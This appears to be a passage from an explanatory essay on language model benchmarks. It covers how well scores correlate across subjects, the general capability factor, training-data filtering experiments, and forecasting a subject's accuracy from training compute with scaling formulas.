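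In September 2026, the organizers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 44.9%. These scores aren't comparable with those on the full exam, because the questions differ. But the gaps between the models are much wider than on MMLU-Pro, where Alibaba's earlier Qwen 3.7 Max was only 3 points behind the leader.

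## Whether broad capability brings narrow knowledge with it

Someone who sees Claude Fable 5.2 beat Qwen4-Max by 35 points on a broad exam like HLE-Diamond will probably assume that it also knows more contract law. The assumption rests on an argument like this:

1. A model that is better in one subject is better in nearly all of them.
2. Subjects that are hard for one model are hard for the others too.
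3. A single number per model therefore accounts for most of the variation in scores.
4. So a model that is better overall will also know more law, virology or accounting.

The three premises are about existing scores and mostly hold, but the conclusion is about what one particular model has learned, which also depends on its training text.

### Better in one subject, better in nearly all

Xie and colleagues analyzed 4,272 open models from an archived Hugging Face leaderboard on 13,232 questions in 56 MMLU subjects. For each pair of subjects, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

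If someone predicts a model's score in one subject from its score in another, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the scores being predicted. Even at a high correlation of r = 0.916, the error is 40% of the standard deviation. If law scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the prediction would typically miss by about 5 points. At the lowest correlation, 0.489, the typical error is 87% of the standard deviation, hardly better than predicting the average for every model. Some of the error is noise from subjects with few questions.

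The sample of 4,272 models is also less varied than its size suggests. Only about 2% come from the official accounts of major developers. The rest are community variants, which hobbyists and companies made by further training or merging a small number of base models. A hundred variants of one Llama model provide much less information than a hundred independently trained models.

Scores on separate tests are less closely correlated than scores on MMLU subjects, which differ less from one another. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different tests and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found positive correlations for all 28 pairs among eight well-known tests, averaging 0.82. But in another comparison, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation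 of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro.

Mixing old and new models inflates such correlations. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and average 30% in both law and chemistry, and the other half are new and average 90% in both. Within each half, scores in each subject have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and law and chemistry scores are uncorrelated. The correlation over the whole sample is still 30² / (30² + 5²) = 0.97, although knowing which of two new models is better at chemistry would not help predict which is better at law.

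### Hard subjects are hard for most models

Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 open models into two random halves and estimated the difficulty of every MMLU question separately in each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of base family and size, and both halves contain models from the same families.

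Comparing families directly is a tougher check. Across the twelve subjects listed earlier for the three size ladders, Llama 70B's order of difficulty has a rank correlation of 0.94 with Gemma 27B's and 0.87 with Qwen 32B's. Its correlation with the order for Llama 1B, which was barely above guessing in most subjects, is 0.81. The twelve include some of the easiest and hardest subjects, so the correlations across all 56 would probably be lower.

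The order of subjects changes in some cases. Elementary mathematics ranks lower for Gemma 27B than for Qwen 32B, and moral scenarios ranks near the bottom for Llama 8B but much higher for Llama 70B. Mathematics also ranks higher for nearly every model when the models write out their reasoning.

Paquin and Jain also found that, within the STEM subjects, questions with long chains of reasoning are slightly harder for strong models than the models' general ability would suggest. They scored each question by how many operations a solver has to chain together. After allowing for guessing, a question one standard deviation higher on this scale had log-odds of success 0.30 lower for a model of average ability and 0.39 lower for a model one standard deviation more able.

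### One number per model

Researchers usually look for a general capability factor with principal component analysis. From a table with one row per model and one column per test, it finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. This sum is the first component, and its value for a model summarizes that model in a single number. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variance. A component's share of the variance measures how much of the difference between models it accounts for.

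The share depends directly on the correlations. For K tests on the same scale, where every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance in their standardized scores. If every pair of the 56 MMLU subjects had the median correlation that Xie and colleagues found, it would explain about 92%. If the subjects were uncorrelated, it would explain under 2%.

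Several groups have done this with real scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used eight tests, including MMLU, and base models from 21 families. Krakauer used five tests that companies often report. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to scores from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the data behind Epoch's own capability index, which combines 39 tests.

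| Analysis | Models | Tests | First component or factor | What the second one separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% | Reasoning, mainly mathematics and code |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Simpler mathematics and code from harder mathematics and science |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | No second factor |
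| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Published since 2023 | about 50% | Computer tasks from vision and hard mathematics |

All four analyses found one dominant factor, on which every test they reported had a positive weight. The factor's share of the variance was lowest for Epoch AI, whose tests were the most varied and included navigating a computer desktop, playing a factory-building game and understanding video. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using the five most similar models, which could make models look more alike than they are.

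In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, the top three components accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the third reflected programming. Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9), but capability at the same compute differed between families.

Principal components also pick up noise specific to a single test. Factor analysis is meant to avoid this by counting only the variation that tests share. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports both analyses for a set of tests that includes economically relevant work. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, and the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. The second factor accounted for another 22%, so the first factor missed a substantial difference between models.

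The first component's share also depends on when developers released the models. Krakauer repeated the calculation for four tests in separate periods:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that general ability splits into depth of search and breadth of recall in models trained for long reasoning. This is plausible, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish it. With four models and four tests, the first principal component has to account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. Saturation could also explain the apparent split, because by late 2024 the leading models were close to the maximum on some of these tests, so the remaining differences were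 small and noisy.

Paquin and Jain tested this on MMLU alone. They fitted two statistical models to language models' answers, one with a single ability and one with separate abilities for STEM and everything else. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, but the version with separate abilities predicted held-out answers better. For 83.5% of the language models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The exceptions were mostly models trained for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its ability in other subjects.

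In one study, the 50 models with the highest total scores left out 22% of the top 50 in STEM. Much of this disagreement comes from ranking closely matched models on fewer questions, so it is weaker evidence against using a single score than it first appears. On a random set of questions as large as the STEM set, the top 50 by total score still left out 14.4% of the top 50. On random groups of whole subjects, the figure was 22.4%, about the same as for STEM.

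### Apple's table of single subjects

A general factor that explains scores on whole tests might not explain scores in individual subjects. Krajewski and colleagues, the Apple researchers who trained models on different text mixtures, published a table covering 55 of the 57 MMLU subjects, all but high school mathematics and moral scenarios. For each subject, they fitted an S-curve that predicts a model's overall MMLU accuracy from its accuracy in that subject. When a subject predicts overall accuracy well, overall accuracy usually predicts accuracy in that subject well too. The models had between 40 million and 17.6 billion parameters.

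| Subject | Test questions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| High school psychology | 545 | 0.99 |
| High school government | 193 | 0.98 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 0.92 |
| Professional accounting | 282 | 0.91 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.52 |
| Formal logic | 126 | 0.50 |
| Global facts | 100 | 0.24 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 0.00 |

A subject can have a low R² here even if it depends on general ability, because its accuracy may have varied so little among these models that chance errors hid the trend. If s is the spread of the models' true accuracies in a subject and e is the chance error, the highest possible R² is roughly s² / (s² + e²). At 30% accuracy on 100 questions, e is about 4.6 points. A subject with a spread of 5 points could then reach an R² of at most 0.54, and one with a spread of 15 points could reach 0.91. These are close to the figures for abstract algebra and medical genetics.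 Both subjects could depend on the same general ability, with algebra starting to improve later.

This explanation is less convincing for professional law. The test has 1,534 questions, so the chance error is only about 1.1 points, and even a modest rise in accuracy would have given a high R². Either the models' accuracy barely changed or something went wrong with the fit.

The Apple models' R² of 0.00 in law could mean that their scores were near chance or that the fit failed, and there is a case for each. The 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model, which took about a third of the compute of Apple's largest model, scored 28.5% in law, just above guessing. If the Apple models were stuck at the same level, their law scores would predict very little. But the table lists only the quality of the fits, not the accuracies, so it can't show whether the models were near chance. The R² is also suspicious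 because Krajewski and colleagues report it to four decimal places, as 0.0000. With about 100 models, unrelated numbers would produce a value that small only about once in 20 tries, while a failed fit that returned a flat line would produce it every time.

So the law figure is not good evidence that legal knowledge is separate from general ability, especially since Llama's law scores rose steadily with size. The table gives better support for the opposite view in other narrow subjects. Professional accounting and medical genetics followed the overall score closely, and so did virology, which has an R² of 0.95 if the rows are in alphabetical order. (Larger models can't continue the trend in virology because so many of its answer keys are wrong.)

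A strong general factor can improve the measurement of a narrow subject. Xie and colleagues simulated 100 models taking tests in 18 subjects with 50 to 100 questions each. Estimating each subject from its own questions alone gave substantially larger errors than also using results from the other subjects. Treating all subjects as a single ability worked about as well as the method that used other subjects' results when the subjects were nearly identical, but it was clearly worse once the most distinctive subject's correlation with general ability fell to about 0.95. A model's overall score is therefore useful evidence about its accounting knowledge, particularly when there are few accounting questions, but it can't replace those questions.

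### One ability, or many that grow together

The correlations don't show why scores rise together. Psychologists have argued about this since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed general intelligence as the cause. In studies of people, the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores. Godfrey Thomson replied to Spearman in 1916 that test scores would also be correlated if each test drew on a large sample of small, independent abilities and the samples overlapped. If two tests each use 100 equally important abilities and share 60 of them, their scores will correlate at 0.6 without any general intelligence.

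Krakauer points out that there are additional reasons for language models' scores to be correlated. Developers train them on largely the same internet text, each model is supposed to improve on earlier ones, and companies work toward the tests they expect to be judged on. More training text adds law, chemistry and history at once, which would produce a strong general factor even if learning chemistry did not improve a model's understanding of law.

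Epoch AI calls the two possibilities a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve each one separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

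The second component in Epoch AI's data slightly favors the contingent world, in which gains in one area need not carry over to others. The highest values all belonged to Claude models from 2024 and 2025, which were good at operating computers but not exceptional at advanced mathematics or vision. The lowest belonged to OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and the gains apparently didn't spread to everything else. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because the component was barely distinguishable from noise.

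Earlier comparisons give stronger reasons to doubt that broad capability always brings narrow knowledge with it. Chinchilla was broadly better than Gopher but did no better in moral scenarios, and six versions of Llama-2 70B with similar scores in moral disputes differed by up to 33 points in moral scenarios. Newer models also beat older ones of the same size on MMLU without knowing more of Li's obscure facts. So better training at the same size doesn't reliably add rare facts, though increasing both model size and the amount of training text usually does.

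Even when a better model is more accurate than its rivals on a narrow subject, it may not be accurate enough. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models overall, came first in Dahl and Martínez's test of legal citations but got only about half of them right.

Epoch AI proposes testing the deep view with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for, to see whether scores on it still follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the training data contained.

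### Taking narrow knowledge out

Researchers who train their own models can remove one kind of text from the training data and see how performance changes. If general ability produced the narrow knowledge, removing that text should either make little difference or lower general scores too.

Krajewski and colleagues in effect ran a version of this experiment, for a different purpose, when they trained models only on web data. Those models stayed at chance on code and mathematics but scored more than 10 points above chance on eight other tests, including general knowledge and common sense. Held and colleagues saw a milder case in their web-trained models, which started out weak in the humanities. They attribute this to a shortage of sound legal and philosophical text on the web, which more compute partly made up for.

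In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning that knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

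These models had similar general abilities but differed in one subject because of their training text, so broad capability doesn't guarantee narrow knowledge. This is consistent with the high correlations between subjects in ordinary models, whose developers leave most subjects in the training text. The filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to work with them. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters. A much larger one might be able to reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology it had learned, which this experiment couldn't test.

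A small model can also gain narrow knowledge without being made larger. In the 2020 experiment with RoBERTa, training on summaries of court cases raised the model's law score.

Filtering had a much weaker effect on hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still well above the previous model's 33%.

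The filtered model kept most of the improvement over its predecessor on all three measures. It gained 48 points, 83% of the 57.5 it would have gained without filtering. In log-odds, it kept about 73% of the gain. The filter looks more effective by error rate, because it doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%.

One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on programming, knowledge of computer systems and the ability to carry out a long plan. Moonshot wanted to keep improving all of these, and text about attacks is only one way to learn them. Some attack material may also have got past the filter. General ability alone can't explain the 48-point gain, since the two generations presumably differed in much besides the filter.

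The two cases are consistent because they depend on different things. A fact about a particular pathogen is hard to work out from other facts, so a small model whose training text omits it lacks it. Breaking into a computer draws mostly on skills that a better general model has anyway. Most professional subjects require some of both. By this reasoning, a broadly better model should gain more on a bar question that requires applying a familiar rule to messy facts than on one that depends on an obscure statute missing from its training text.

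## Predicting a subject's score before a model is trained

A developer who wants to know how a model will do in accounting before paying to train it can ask people who follow the field for their best guess, or train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to their scores and extend the curve. Both methods have a track record, though mostly on whole tests rather than single subjects.

### Human forecasts of the best MMLU score

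In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best MMLU score any model would reach by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The 73 forecasters' average for June 2022 was 57.1%. Gopher passed that score in December 2021, six months early, and Chinchilla passed their forecast for June 2023 in March 2022, 15 months early.

Forecasters on the same platform, Hypermind, tried again in mid-2022, when they already knew Chinchilla's score. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt compared their new forecast with the outcome, which was GPT-4's 86.4%:

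| Forecast made in | Target date | Expected best score | Actual best score | Points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.6% | 10.5 |
| 2021 | June 2023 | 63.4% | 86.4% | 23.0 |
| Mid-2022 | June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 |

Steinhardt said at the time that 72.5% looked too low, because just combining two published advances would give about 74.2%. These were Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and training data, and the extra mathematical text used to train Google's Minerva model.

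Other forecasters did better. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best, narrowly ahead of Steinhardt, who gave about a one-in-three chance to a score at least as high as GPT-4's. Steinhardt had expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, and some from better step-by-step prompts and perhaps from letting models look things up. GPT-4 set its record with an ordinary five-example prompt and no lookup, so the gain came from the model itself.

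In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions) made similar errors. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given the eventual MMLU outcome a probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 7.2%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate but still didn't beat the trend rule, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, unlike MMLU scores.

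Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who predicted the best scores on five tests about a year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 7 points too high for the programming test SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low for a test of computer use, and 20 points too low for the cybersecurity test Cybench. None of the five is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by then MMLU scores had little room left to rise. Underestimates have continued. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January 2026 forecast of how long a software task AI could handle already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

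All these forecasters were predicting a record score, so they had to guess what companies would build, how much compute they would use and when they would publish, as well as how such a model would score. A fitted curve estimates only the accuracy for a given amount of compute.

### A curve from compute to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues, the Apple researchers, proposed a formula that goes directly from training compute C to accuracy:

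−ln(Q′) = A / C^α

Q′ is accuracy corrected for chance, as described earlier, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. A and α are positive constants that differ from test to test. Each tenfold increase in compute divides −ln(Q′) by 10^α.

A plain power law for accuracy could only flatten as compute grows, but several real curves get steeper before they flatten. Applying the power law to the logarithm of Q′, which is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1, allows for this shape. On a four-option test, the resulting curve is steepest where Q′ = 1/e, at an accuracy of about 53%.

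Suppose a small model gets 40% in some four-option subject, and a model with ten times the compute gets 55%.

1. The rescaled accuracies are (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20 and (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40.
2. Their negative logarithms are 1.609 and 0.916.
3. The ratio of these is 1.756, so α = log₁₀(1.756) ≈ 0.24.
4. After another tenfold increase in compute, the negative logarithm should be 0.916 / 1.756 = 0.522.
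5. That gives Q′ = e^(−0.522) = 0.59, and an accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.59, or about 70%.

A straight line through the same two scores also predicts 70%. The choice of curve starts to matter further out:

| Compute | Apple's formula | Straight line | S-curve (chance-corrected log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 100 times | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| 1,000 times | 81% | 85% | 87% |
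| 10,000 times | 88% | 100% | 95% |

All three pass exactly through the known scores, so those scores can't help anyone choose between them.

A second version of the formula separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

−ln(Q′) = A / N^α + B / D^β

The formula for predicting accuracy resembles Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, but it omits the constant E because a good enough model could in principle answer every question correctly. With the published constants for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it predicts an accuracy of about 49% for a model the size of Apple's largest. It also predicts that doubling either the parameters or the training tokens would add between 4 and 5 points. A developer could use such a result to decide which to increase.

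### How well the curves predicted larger models

Krajewski and colleagues tested the formulas by training 130 models with up to 17.6 billion parameters on up to 357 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B took about 19 times as much compute as the largest of these. They fitted the constants on the runs that used less compute, then predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much.

The twelve main tests include school science, common sense, trivia, math word problems and programming, but not MMLU. The predictions were off by 2.0 points on average. The smallest error was 0.5 points, on school science questions, and the largest was 5.6, on the word problems.

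The usual alternative has two stages. A developer first predicts loss, or the probability that a model will give to correct answers, from compute, and then converts that into accuracy with a second curve. Meta did this for Llama 3. Krajewski and colleagues compared both approaches, and the averages they report match the five multiple-choice tests among the twelve:

| Method | Average miss on larger models | R² on the models used for fitting |
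|---|---|---|
| Direct formula | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Direct, more flexible curve with a bend | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
| Two stages, straight-line conversion | 4.4 points | 0.943 |
| Two stages, S-curve conversion | 4.7 points | 0.974 |

The two-stage forecast's errors are attributed to compounding, since a mistake in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy. The second stage, which converts loss to accuracy, worked well alone. Loss on ordinary text tracked overall MMLU accuracy with an R² of about 0.97 to 0.98, slightly lower than for most other tests. Using two stages also lets the developer check whether the loss or the conversion was wrong when a forecast fails.

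The flexible curve fit the scores of existing models most closely but predicted the scores of new models less accurately than the simple formula did. A close fit to existing scores is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

The 6.7-fold range is also fairly short, less than the step from Llama 8B to 70B, so a developer planning a much larger model has to extrapolate further. Krajewski and colleagues mention that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on a programming test from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute. The average followed a smooth trend, but results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew.

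### A trial on single subjects

Yang and colleagues published Qwen 2.5 scores that allow a rough test of the direct formula on MMLU subjects. The number of parameters grows 4.7-fold from the 1.5B model to the 7B model and 4.6-fold from 7B to 32B. If compute grew in proportion to parameters, the formula can predict the 32B score from the other two. The table uses direct answering and the corrected Qwen sizes.

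| | 1.5B | 7B | Predicted for 32B | Actual 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 53.9% | 67.8% | 79% | 79.5% |
| All mathematics questions | 39.4% | 57.1% | 73% | 76.3% |
| Professional law | 36% | 48% | 61% | 60% |
| Moral disputes | 54% | 70% | 82% | 81% |
| International law | 64% | 76% | 85% | 83% |
| Jurisprudence | 69% | 76% | 82% | 87% |
| Moral scenarios | 31% | 33% | 35% | 68% |

Six of the seven predictions are within 5 points of the actual scores. This accuracy is surprising for a curve fitted to only two models, and is partly luck. The prediction for professional law was within a point, although that subject had an R² of zero in Apple's table. The prediction for moral scenarios missed by 33 points because the score jumped only at larger model sizes.

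### Why a forecast for one subject can fail

Scores near chance are almost useless for predicting how larger models will score. Krajewski and colleagues leave out models that score less than 5 points above guessing, because their noisy scores disturb the fit. That rule would not have helped with moral scenarios, where the scores of 31% and 33% are both more than 5 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Krajewski and colleagues also found that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test. A developer whose small models do well in psychology therefore can't assume that those models are large enough to forecast algebra scores.

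The constants also apply to only one mixture of training text. Krajewski and colleagues trained models on web pages alone, and the same formula described their scores on eight general tests well once new constants had been fitted. The models stayed at chance in code and mathematics, so there was no curve to fit. A developer that adds a large collection of court decisions to its next model's training text can't rely on the law curve from its last model.

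Outsiders also often don't know how much compute a model will use. In the worked example, the forecast of 70% assumes ten times the compute of the 55% model. With five times the compute, the formula would give 65%, and with twenty times, 73%. Better methods have the same effect as extra compute. If they cut the compute a model needs threefold in a year, as one earlier estimate suggests, a model trained a year later with the same compute would reach 75%.

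Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formulas only to models that had only been pre-trained, and they warn that later instruction tuning can change accuracy enough to require a different formula. The change is probably a few points for most subjects, but it can be far larger for moral scenarios.

Flawed answer keys lower the score that even a perfect model could reach. Krajewski and colleagues handle this by adding a constant to the formula:

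−ln(Q′) = A / C^α + E

The highest possible rescaled accuracy is then e^(−E). If wrong answer keys limit the subject in the worked example to 90%, the forecast after the next tenfold increase falls only from 70% to 68%, but the one after that falls from 81% to 77%. Ignoring the ceiling causes little error until scores get close to it.

Estimating the ceiling from model scores is risky. On PIQA, a common-sense test, adding the ceiling as an extra constant cut the average prediction error from 1.5 points to 0.2. But on a set of web search questions, the same method implied that no model could score above 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely. The models had scored too far below the real maximum to estimate it from their scores. For an MMLU subject, it is better to take the ceiling from a manual check of the answer keys, like the one that put a perfect model's virology score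 at 50–62%.

Some human forecasters make the opposite mistake and forget that scores have a maximum. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI noticed that some predictions for a machine learning test were higher than the best score its tasks seemed to allow.

### What to report besides the estimate

A forecast of 70% means little without a range. Part of the range comes from the number of questions, and a forecaster can calculate that part. In the worked example, an error in the larger model's score grows about 1.7-fold by the time it reaches the forecast, and an error in the smaller model's score carries over almost in full with the opposite sign. If the chance errors are independent, the 90% range is:

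| Questions in the subject | Forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100, like abstract algebra | 70% | 52–87% |
| 1,534, like professional law | 70% | 65–74% |

These ranges assume that the formula is exactly right and the compute is known, so a realistic range is wider. Adding models of different sizes would narrow it. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors but no calibrated ranges. Steinhardt thinks most novices make their 95% ranges too narrow.

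When a subject's small models score near chance, it is more useful to give separate probabilities to two outcomes, one in which accuracy stays flat and one in which it rises sharply, than to give a range around the central estimate. For Qwen in moral scenarios, no reasonable range around 35% would have included 68%. Results from other model families, or from a version of the test with one story at a time, could inform the probabilities.

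The forecaster should also list the conditions the predicted score depends on: the compute, the number of tokens, the mixture of text, any training after pre-training, how the questions are asked, and the assumed ceiling on accuracy. If the developer later changes one of these, readers can tell whether the forecast was bad or was made for a different model.

Finally, it helps to publish a test of the formula on the largest existing model. The forecaster predicts that model's score from the smaller models alone and reports the error next to that of a straight-line fit. If the formula is no more accurate than the line, there is little reason to prefer it for a model that hasn't been trained.
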